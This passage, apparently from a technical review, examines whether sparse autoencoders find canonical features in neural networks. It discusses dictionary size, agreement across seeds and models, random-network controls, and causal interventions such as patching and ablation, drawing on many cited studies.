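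They compare this to choosing a small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, this person would need a second word that cancels the sidewalk, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would be more useful.

The guarantee holds only if the SAE uses the same number of latents per text, *K*, as the true description, its error is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, and, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other. Even then, the guarantee is fairly weak. If the prevalence of the *i*-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of atoms grows only as the square root of the dictionary size, *m*, so a dictionary 32 times as large guarantees about 5.7 times as many atoms. In simulations, the SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than guaranteed.

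### How a lost parent can return

"Labrador" never occurs without "dog", so Theorem 2 does not cover this pair. Theorem 3 extends the result to families in which a parent atom is active whenever one of its two children is. If the dictionary has room for all three members of every common family, the SAE should have a latent that is active on nearly the same texts as the parent, and another latent for each child.

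The theorem fixes when these latents are active, but not their exact directions. Write *p* for the parent and *c* for the child. For any λ ≥ 0,

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p)

The two latents on the right-hand side are active on exactly the same texts as the originals, but the child's direction has changed. The data therefore cannot determine how much of "dog" belongs in the direction for "labrador".

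Peng and colleagues use this to explain why a broad latent might disappear as the dictionary grows and later return. If an SAE has only one latent for the family "pet", "dog" and "cat", that latent's direction is mostly "pet" and it is active on all pets. With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active on pets in general. With three, "pet" can have its own latent again. Peng and colleagues call the blends "molecules" and the temporary loss of the broad latent "mesoscale" splitting.

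This result differs from that of Dorrell, who proved that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both "dog" and "labrador", because the two assume different kinds of sparsity. Dorrell's loss penalises total strength, so merging two latents into one reduces the penalty. The SAEs in Theorem 3 may use up to *K* latents for each text without penalty, so they gain nothing just by using fewer, and two latents can track a parent and a child whose strengths vary separately. Consistent with this, Dorrell found no such pairs on the training text of a GPT-2 SAE with a strength penalty, while Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs in their largest SAE for one model, including "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane". The comparison is rough because the models and the criteria for a pair were different.

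### Tests on text-embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, for two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models turn a whole text into a single vector, whereas GPT-2's residual stream has a vector for every token, so the results do not directly show how SAEs behave inside a model that generates text.

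The first prediction was that many latents in a small SAE would have a match in every larger one. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had such a match. When the researchers matched latents by the texts that activated them, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theorem predicts.

Next they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one SAE had a match in another, so at least 41% had none. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of the PCA directions matched, with a median of 1%, so similarity between the collections alone probably doesn't explain the overlap between SAEs. But PCA is a weak baseline, because small changes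 in the data can rotate directions with nearly equal variance into one another.

The third test looked for parent latents that disappear and return. For words starting with "a", the broadest latent was active on the following shares of examples with each two-letter beginning:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
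| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized SAE, separate narrow latents activated on most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" examples in place of the general latent. The largest SAE had both the narrow latents and the general one.

The number of latents an SAE could use per text also changed with dictionary size. SAEs with up to 4,096 latents could use 32, while the two largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the dip disappeared. The parent may therefore have been lost because the SAE could use too few latents at once, not because its dictionary was too small. The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of dictionary size, but good evidence that a setting of the SAE can cause splitting. The persistence result does not have this problem, since they reproduced it with a limit of 128 at every dictionary size.

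### Whether the two papers conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the two papers make the comparison in opposite directions. Leask and colleagues look for latents in a larger SAE that the smaller one lacks, while Peng and colleagues check which of the smaller SAE's latents the larger ones keep. A larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's entries and still add thousands of new ones, so the recovery principle predicts that small dictionaries are incomplete.

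Their matching rules are also lenient. Both count two directions as similar if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In the coloured-shapes example, "blue" and "blue square" have a cosine of 0.707, so they would count as a match. Matching by activity is stricter in this case. If all nine combinations are equally common, the correlation between the two latents is 0.5, below Peng and colleagues' threshold of 0.7. Their activity-based figures of 60% and 66% are therefore better evidence that the same parts persist.

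The main disagreement is about compounds. Leask and colleagues found them in a large dictionary and expect still larger ones to contain more. Peng and colleagues expect compounds to break up into atoms once the dictionary is large enough and the SAE is allowed to use enough latents at once. In their largest Gemini SAE, the directions for different two-letter beginnings were nearly perpendicular, with a median cosine of 0.008, compared with 0.144 in an SAE a quarter of the size. This would be expected if the directions no longer shared an "a" component. But Peng and colleagues identified compounds in the smaller SAEs by treating the largest SAE's latents as atoms, and a larger dictionary might split those too.

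A shortage of latents does not obviously explain the GPT-2 result, because the dictionary that Leask and colleagues decomposed had 64 latents per activation dimension, while the largest dictionaries in the embedding experiments had 43 and 32. A sparsity setting that was too strict could explain it, since the GPT-2 SAEs used only about 40 latents per token at every size. Training large GPT-2 SAEs with a looser setting and repeating the meta-SAE analysis would test this.

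### Dictionary size as resolution

Peng and colleagues compare training larger SAEs to building larger particle accelerators, which can reveal more fundamental particles. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, also borrow from physics, but they want a method that does not depend on choosing an atomic unit. They note that a "scientist" latent in a small SAE may split into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger one, and compare this to using a finer resolution.

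Greenspan and colleagues model their approach on renormalisation, the procedure physicists use to derive a coarser, effective theory from a detailed one. A physicist averages over the fine detail and adjusts the remaining quantities so that the coarse predictions stay the same. In physics, the scale is a distance or an energy. A neural network has no obvious scale, so the group distinguishes scales the network learns from scales a tool imposes.

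A network has limited capacity and data, so it learns structure only down to some level of detail, which Greenspan and colleagues call an implicit cutoff. One possible sign of this cutoff is that activations vary very little along many directions. An analyst sets an explicit cutoff by choosing a dictionary size or a number of clusters. Greenspan and colleagues argue that the explicit cutoff should not be finer than the implicit one. By this standard, splitting the base64 latent into letters and digits is informative if the network treats the two differently, but further splits would be artefacts if they separate things that the network treats alike.

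Greenspan and colleagues compare dictionary size to a control setting that moves the analysis from one regime to another, and do not regard it as a scale. To count as a proper change of scale, a step from a large dictionary to a small one would need a rule for which details to drop and a guarantee that changes in those details cannot alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. Their paper is a research agenda, and standard SAEs come with no such guarantee.

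The comparison with resolution works best when each fine part belongs to one coarse part. When physicists average a grid of atoms in blocks, each atom falls in a single block. But the "Einstein" latent in GPT-2 shares components with "scientist", "famous person" and "Germany". Enlarging a dictionary can therefore combine several broad latents as well as divide one.

There is some evidence that networks organise features from coarse to fine. Greenspan and colleagues cite Matryoshka SAEs, which consist of nested dictionaries of increasing width. The narrow dictionaries learn broad features, and finer features appear only in the wider dictionaries. But a narrow dictionary has to cover as much as it can with few latents, so it would favour broad features however the network organised its features.

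Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used a different method that describes MLP activations in terms of groups of neurons that are active together. When they applied the method to its own results and asked for fewer groups, features for JavaScript and Python merged into one for programming. Having fewer groups forces some merging, so their finding about neurons is more informative. Features for the days of the week shared a core set of neurons and differed in a few others, which promoted or suppressed particular days. The neurons are part of the network whatever the method, but the method determined which ones to group together.

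### Choosing a size by description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the dictionary size: among SAEs that are accurate enough, prefer the one that gives the shortest description of the activations. They imagine sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each activation, the sender has to specify which latents are active and how strongly. With *D* latents in the dictionary, an average of L₀ active at once and *B* bits for each strength, the message takes at most about

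L₀(B + log₂ D) bits

A larger dictionary usually allows fewer active latents, but identifying each one takes more bits. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits.

The other extreme is a lookup table with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives only about 2,006. They appear to have multiplied *B* by log₂ *D* instead of adding the two. The SAE still has the shortest description, but it loses 7% of the variance in the activations, while the other two methods lose none.

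They tested the rule on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small spots, and the very wide ones learned almost whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

The rule can also reject some splits that would increase sparsity. Suppose 10% of texts are in French and 10% are recipes, independently, so 1% are French recipes. If every latent is either on or off, separate latents for "French" and "recipe" need 0.938 bits per text. Three exclusive latents, for French recipes, other French texts and other recipes, need 0.954, so the rule favours two. If French recipes instead make up 5% of texts and the two 10% figures stay the same, the two latents still need 0.938 bits but the three need only 0.859, so the rule favours three. The preferred parts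 can therefore depend on which texts an analyst collects, as they can under Dorrell's loss.

The rule leaves several other decisions to the analyst, beginning with how much error to allow. Applying the formula to the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, with 7 bits per strength, gives the following:

| Dictionary size | Reconstruction error | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 584 |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 788 |
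| 12,288 | 1.46 | 904 |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 958 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 1,035 |

An analyst who accepts an error of up to 2.0 would choose 3,072 latents, and one who accepts no more than 1.5 would choose 12,288. This is only an illustration, because Ayonrinde and colleagues would first train several SAEs to the same accuracy. But in their procedure, too, the analyst first chooses a tolerance, then decides which SAEs to compare and how precisely to record the strengths.

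The choice of code also affects which latents are kept. Ayonrinde and colleagues normally encode each latent separately, so that people can understand each one on its own. They also consider a code that includes "bird" only after "animal". This code is always shorter than one that uses mutually exclusive latents for birds and other animals, so it favours keeping the general "animal" latent, which a sparsity penalty would remove.

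The coloured shapes show how much this choice can matter. If all nine combinations are equally common and the code treats each latent separately, the six-latent dictionary needs 5.5 bits per object and the nine-latent one 4.5, so the rule favours the compounds. A code that uses the fact that every object has exactly one colour and one shape needs 3.2 bits with either dictionary. The only remaining difference is the number of bits needed to send the dictionary itself, and six directions take fewer than nine.

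## Whether repeated analyses and separately trained models agree

Training an SAE twice with the same dictionary size, sparsity and training data can produce two different dictionaries, because each run starts from random weights. Those weights depend on the seed, a number unrelated to the network under study. If runs with different seeds return the same latents, the latents probably reflect the network or the data. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, treat agreement between runs as a precondition for canonical units, since a set of parts that changes from run to run cannot be unique.

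Agreement between runs is evidence of discovery only if nothing else the runs share could have produced it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) gives an example. Another group had matched latents across neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. The collection's developers later told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it had started from the same seed, so the matches probably depended partly on the seed.

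The same problem may affect a result in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, which compares SAEs trained on little data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE trained on 5 million tokens, two separate matching procedures picked the same counterpart for 76% of latents, although only 28% were close matches. In two of the three published examples, the matched latents have the same position number in both SAEs (2782 in one case). With thousands of latents to choose from, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same random weights. The two latents numbered 2782 have little else in common, since one responds to the word "average" and the other to mathematical formatting.

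### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained nine top-k SAEs on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this twice, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

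By this standard, two runs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents recur across seeds.

Longer training raised the overlap between SAEs, while larger dictionaries and more active latents per token lowered it. Older SAEs with a penalty on total strength (the L1 penalty) agreed more than top-k SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Leask and colleagues used smaller SAEs of the older kind, which helps explain why they found close counterparts for 94% of latents in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima in the SAE's loss, which mean that training can stop at different solutions.

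Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. Paulo and Belrose tested this by having a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and predictions based on its description were correct 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The latent paired with it in another run had a similarity to it of only 0.10. Shared latents scored higher on average, but an analyst who trained a single SAE would still miss some interpretable latents.

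### Whether each run samples from a larger set

The missing latents suggest that two runs could disagree even if the features are real. A network may have far more features than a dictionary can hold, and each run may find a different subset of them.

Some latents must recur much more reliably than others. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would be missing from all eight others, far below the observed 35%. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this directly with 96 top-k SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the latents in a run reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

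Part of the difference comes from how often a latent is active, as Peng and colleagues would predict from their recovery principle. In Song and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, the average similarity between paired latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. But Paulo and Belrose also found frequently active latents with no counterpart in other runs.

Song and colleagues then tested whether runs can disagree when there is a correct answer. They built artificial data from known features and scored each dictionary by its average similarity to those features, and to the dictionaries from other runs:

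| Known features | Dictionary size | Similarity to the known features | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When an SAE has more latents than it needs, several directions can represent the same feature about equally well, and different training runs learn different ones. An SAE with too few latents cannot represent every feature, so runs can also differ in which features they leave out. Nobody knows how many latents an SAE of a given language model needs, so disagreement between SAEs is weak evidence that the model has no fixed features.

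If the sampling explanation is right and the set of features is finite, every latent should eventually reappear given enough runs. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents unique to one run fell slowly as they added runs, and that a curve levelling off above zero fitted the data much better than one falling to zero. This counts against the explanation, but nine runs are too few to establish where the share would settle.

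### Different directions in a shared subspace

Runs can also differ because they use different directions to describe the same region of activation space. Suppose a network represents something as a point in a plane, as researchers have found for the days of the week, which form a circle. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any point in the plane, using positive strengths for at most two of them at once. The same three directions rotated by 60 degrees work equally well. Each direction in one set is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, so their cosine similarity is at most 0.5. Two SAEs could therefore both reconstruct every point in the plane but share no latents under the 0.7 rule.

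Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Separate runs nearly always found the other 80, but a latent from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. In GPT-2, the directions of unstable latents were also concentrated in a region that was similar from run to run, but this region was large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space. Finding it again is much less informative than finding a particular plane again, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable latent.

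They also tested how much the unstable latents matter by switching off latents in the SAE. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, so the latents that recur contribute most of the reconstruction. They removed more of the unstable latents because those are active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned fragments of words in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones. More training did not eliminate the unstable latents, which still made up about 8% of the total after 10 billion tokens.

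### Changing the type of autoencoder

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same dictionary size and similar numbers of active latents:

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 89.2% | 52% | 9.8% |

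The ReLU SAE was the most reproducible and the least accurate. But Song and colleagues found that top-k SAEs were among the most consistent on Pythia, with an average similarity of 0.80, and that standard ReLU SAEs did worse. The two results may be compatible because the measures differ. Song and colleagues averaged over every pair of latents, and the many rarely active latents in their ReLU SAE lowered its average. They also tuned each type of SAE to be as consistent as possible. Their 0.80 is an average similarity, so it does not contradict Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is the share of latents that passed a strict test.

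*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that agreement within one type of SAE can also come from an assumption built into that type. A ReLU latent is active wherever a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a threshold, which means it is active on one side of a flat boundary. If activations form three clusters at distances 1, 2 and 3 along a line, a latent that is active beyond 2.5 isolates the last cluster, but no single flat boundary can isolate the middle one. A hundred ReLU SAEs could therefore agree with each other and all lack a latent for the middle cluster.

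JumpReLU latents have the same limitation. Top-k latents compete with each other, so the region where each one is active can be more complicated, but every input activates the same number of latents. To test the effect of this fixed number, Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. A top-k SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster occupied. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs could use more latents for clusters that occupied more dimensions.

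They then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to an activation's distance from learned reference points. In an experiment with clusters in a plane, they scored how well the best latent picked out each cluster, with 1 for a perfect match. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate, while SpaDE scored 1 on both. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE also had the latents that best matched single image classes, including perfect matches for tench and French horns.

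These tests favour SpaDE, because Hindupur and colleagues designed it for the properties they were testing and used only concepts that exclude each other. They do not present it as the best SAE in general, and SpaDE also split one of the artificial clusters in two. But the experiments show that changing the type of SAE can reveal or hide a group of activations that is plainly in the data.

Treating a concept as a direction is also a choice. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with treating concepts as points. A method based on directions could represent the circle of weekdays with a few directions that span its plane, while a method based on points could place landmarks around it. Both can recover the circle, but they give different lists of parts.

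### Making dictionaries stable by design

Some researchers have tried to remove the dependence on the seed by restricting which dictionaries an SAE can learn. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every direction to be close to a weighted average of real activations. Since using all the activations would be impractical, they first group them into 32,000 clusters and take the centre of each. The dictionary is then

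D = WC + Λ

where the rows of *C* are the cluster centres, the rows of *D* are the dictionary's directions, and each row of *W* contains non-negative weights that add up to one. The correction Λ lets each direction move slightly away from its weighted average.

On DINOv2, the average similarity between paired directions from different runs rose from 0.54 for an ordinary top-k SAE to 0.93. The reconstruction was almost as good, explaining 89.3% of the variance compared with 89.5%.

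This stability is weaker evidence of discovery than the same score from unrestricted SAEs would be. A method that always returned the same arbitrary directions would score a perfect 1 and reveal nothing about the network. The archetypal SAE's directions depend on the network through the cluster centres, but they have much less freedom to vary than those of an unrestricted SAE. In the published pseudocode, *W* also starts as an identity matrix, so each direction starts at a cluster centre, and runs that share *C* start from the same dictionary. This is a milder form of the circularity in LHCb's fit to the X(3872).

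Better evidence comes from tests whose outcome the restriction does not guarantee. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, passed them through vision models, and checked whether single latents could be used to identify which objects were present. Accuracy was about 95% for the archetypal SAEs and about 82% for top-k SAEs. They also compared dictionaries with the directions that image classifiers use to recognise each class. For ConvNeXt, the average similarity of the best-matching direction was up to 0.56 for an archetypal SAE and 0.17 for a top-k SAE. This comparison is less convincing, because a classifier's direction for a class may lie close to the average activation for that class, which would favour archetypal SAEs because they are built on averages.

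Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents from several unrestricted runs, removed near-duplicates, built a new SAE from those that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The stability here is partly discovered, since the recurring latents appeared without any restriction. But further training made some of the latents less reproducible, so the ordinary loss does not always favour the stable dictionary.

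### Networks that have learned nothing

If a method finds interpretable parts in a network with random weights, interpretability alone cannot show that the parts were learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on copies with randomised weights, and on the models before training. In a further control, they replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token occurred.

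Heap and colleagues had a language model describe a sample of latents from each SAE, then tested how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activated those latents. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. Only the noise control scored close to chance.

The latents differed, however. In the random networks, most latents were active on only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so its SAE may correctly describe a real but very simple computation. An interpretability score measures how well a description fits a latent, so a latent can score well even in a network that has learned nothing.

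When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable across seeds, although many still had good interpretability scores. At least for this model, stability is therefore a better test than interpretability for distinguishing a trained network from a random one, because an SAE does not produce stable latents from just any activations.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. In some SAEs, the decoder directions or encoder weights stayed at their random starting values. In others, the decoder directions could move only within about 37 degrees of where they began (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 on a test of whether single latents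 track known concepts, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

The result suggests another reason why the random seed affects which dictionary an SAE learns. Korznikov and colleagues had noticed that an SAE's loss nearly stops improving while its directions are still close to their random starting values. If small adjustments to random directions are enough for a good score, SAEs that start from different directions are unlikely to learn the same dictionary.

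They also tested whether good reconstruction shows that an SAE has found the right features. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%.

### Separately trained models

The comparisons so far each concern a single network. If networks that started from different weights develop the same features, the features cannot be accidents of one training run. Olah and colleagues called this recurrence of features universality, and reported neurons that detect curves in several vision networks. Those neurons are valuable evidence because they were found without an SAE. Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different language models, but they used SAEs to do so.

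Directions in two models cannot be compared directly, because each model has its own coordinates and may have a different number of dimensions. Researchers can instead run both models on the same text and compare when their latents are active. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Junxuan Wang and colleagues, who matched latents across language models with different architectures. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* cites Michael Lan and colleagues, who found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar across language models. As with different seeds, similar spaces do not imply identical latents.

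The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 paper by Huh, Cheung and colleagues, argues more broadly that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. To measure convergence, the researchers took captioned images and found each image's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two models have in common. It rose with the language models' ability, but only to about 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

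Later work has supported part of the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues learned to translate between the vector spaces of different text-embedding models without matching pairs of vectors to learn from, which would be very hard if the spaces did not have similar shapes. But in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued that common similarity scores increase with the width and depth of networks even when there is no shared structure. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall shape disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

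### Three sources of agreement

When two models agree, the cause may be the world, their training data or the method of comparison, and different experiments separate these.

The method's effect on agreement is the easiest to test, because an analyst can apply the same method to random networks or a different method to the same models. SAEs trained on two random networks could both have a latent for the token "the", because both networks receive the same text. An analyst who compared only when the latents activate might report a universal feature that neither network had learned. Cross-model comparisons therefore need the random-network control as much as studies of a single model do.

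Shared training data is harder to rule out as an explanation for agreement. Many language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, so they are likely to represent HTTP requests and legal citations whether or not these categories matter beyond those pages. Training models on separate collections would help, but two collections of English text still share the habits of English writers. Jha and colleagues' result has this limitation because all their models process text.

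Comparing vision and language models comes closer to testing whether models agree because of something in the world. But people wrote the captions while looking at the images, so the captions already reflect human choices about what to mention. Peng and colleagues point out a similar pattern in human languages, nearly all of which have words for "river", "red" and "to drink". The overlap may reflect the world, people's needs, or both.

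Even complete agreement of the kind that Huh and colleagues describe would not settle which dictionary is right. Suppose that two models with the same number of dimensions placed every input at exactly the same distances from every other. Leaving aside a constant shift, the activations of one model would be a rotated or mirrored copy of the other's, *Qx* instead of *x*. If a dictionary *A* describes the first model, so that x = Az, then

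Qx = (QA)z

and the rotated dictionary *QA* describes the second model with exactly the same strengths. This is true of every dictionary that fits the first model, including a scrambled one, so the models would agree about the shape of the activations without favouring any way of dividing them into parts.

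## What interventions show about the parts a model uses

Two dictionaries can rebuild an activation equally well but leave different results when someone removes a part. The toy activation (2.2, 1.6) equals both 1 × d₁ + 2 × d₃ and 2.2 × d₁ + 1.6 × d₂. Deleting the d₁ part leaves (1.2, 1.6) if the other part is d₃, but (0, 1.6) if it is d₂. An analyst who thinks that d₁ stands for French can put each of these activations back into the network and check which one makes the network treat the text as a recipe in another language. This experiment is an intervention, in which a researcher changes something inside the network while it runs and observes the effect on the output.

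### Decoding and use

A reconstruction score describes activations only as they normally occur, so it can't show what the network does with them. Joshi and colleagues place such evidence on the lowest rung of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which ranks causal questions by the evidence needed to answer them. Suppose an activation predicts whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer may have caused both the activation and the refusal. If a researcher changes the activation and the model refuses more often, the activation affects refusal on the prompts tested. This doesn't show that the activation is the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect extends to new kinds of prompt.

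Decoding can also mislead researchers about the form of a representation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. A weighted sum of the numbers in an activation predicts this count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), as it would if the model stored the count along one direction. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a curve that twists through about six dimensions.

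### Patching, steering and ablation

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used all three common interventions to find out how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model's activations for the twelve months form a circle, so the model might take six steps around that circle. Or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 into February.

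Patching copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "six months after October", and record the activation h_s at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run it on a target prompt, such as "two months after April", and stop at the same place, where the activation is h_t.
3. Replace the part of h_t that lies in a chosen subspace with the corresponding part of h_s:

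h = h_t + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_t)

4. Let the model finish, and read its answer.

The columns of *R* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. For example, if h_t = (3, 1), h_s = (5, 4) and *R* is the first axis, the patched activation is (5, 1). If the subspace holds only the starting month, the model should now answer December, two months after October.

Feucht and colleagues found *R* with distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and trains *R* until the patches produce the predicted answers. At the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18, patches of the starting month or the offset gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while patches of the answer itself now worked. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

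Patching between tasks then distinguished the two hypotheses. After a patch from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model output 14, or sometimes 114. The patch should not have carried the number 14 if the model had moved around a circle of twelve months. Across the months prompts, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and the patch never made it name a month. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers even though both mean March. At the last token, probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

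Steering changes an activation in a chosen way, without copying from a source prompt. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on addition problems to read the sum *n* as an angle, 2πn/T, on several circles with periods *T* such as 2, 5 and 10. "Four months after March" has the sum 7. To change it to 6, they turned the angle on the period-10 circle from 252 to 216 degrees and adjusted the other circles to match, so that the model should answer June instead of July. This worked for months, weekdays and hours, although they had trained the probes only on addition problems. However, the steering required a scaling factor of ten, which suggests that these features may not fully control the later layers.

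Ablation removes a part, usually by setting it to zero. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, that write strongly to the subspace for the sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When they instead ablated all the other neurons in that MLP, accuracy was still 86%.

Interventions can mislead too. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace may also hold unrelated features in superposition, so that ablating it removes more than the analyst intends. Other parts of the network may make up for the damage. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) reports that adding noise to subspaces with a recognisable geometric structure had a weaker effect in later layers than in the first. It suggests this happens because information spreads quickly across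 tokens and layers, which lets the model rebuild what the noise destroyed. Ablating one part at a time can miss such backups, which is one reason some methods for decomposing weights search for the most damaging combination of ablations.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction turns experiments like these into a general test. The analyst proposes an algorithm *A* with named variables and aligns each variable with some part of the network *N*. In the months example, the variables are the starting month, the offset and their sum. For every variable *V*, input *x* and source input *s*, the test requires that

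N(x; V ← s) = A(x; V ← s)

The left side is the network's answer to *x* when the part aligned with *V* takes the value it has on *s*. The right side is the algorithm's answer after the same swap. A test can also swap several variables at once, using values from different sources. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested swaps for which the two sides agree.

A more general condition, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out, uses a map τ from network states to algorithm states and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm:

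τ(N after intervention I) = A after intervention ω(I)

As in a duality, translating before the change must give the same result as translating after it. But many network states usually correspond to one state of the algorithm, so the translation works only from the network to the algorithm.

The parts need not be neurons. An analyst can apply an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to a layer's activation, swap some of the resulting numbers, and apply φ⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates. Distributed alignment search normally restricts φ to rotations.

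### Many explanations of one small network

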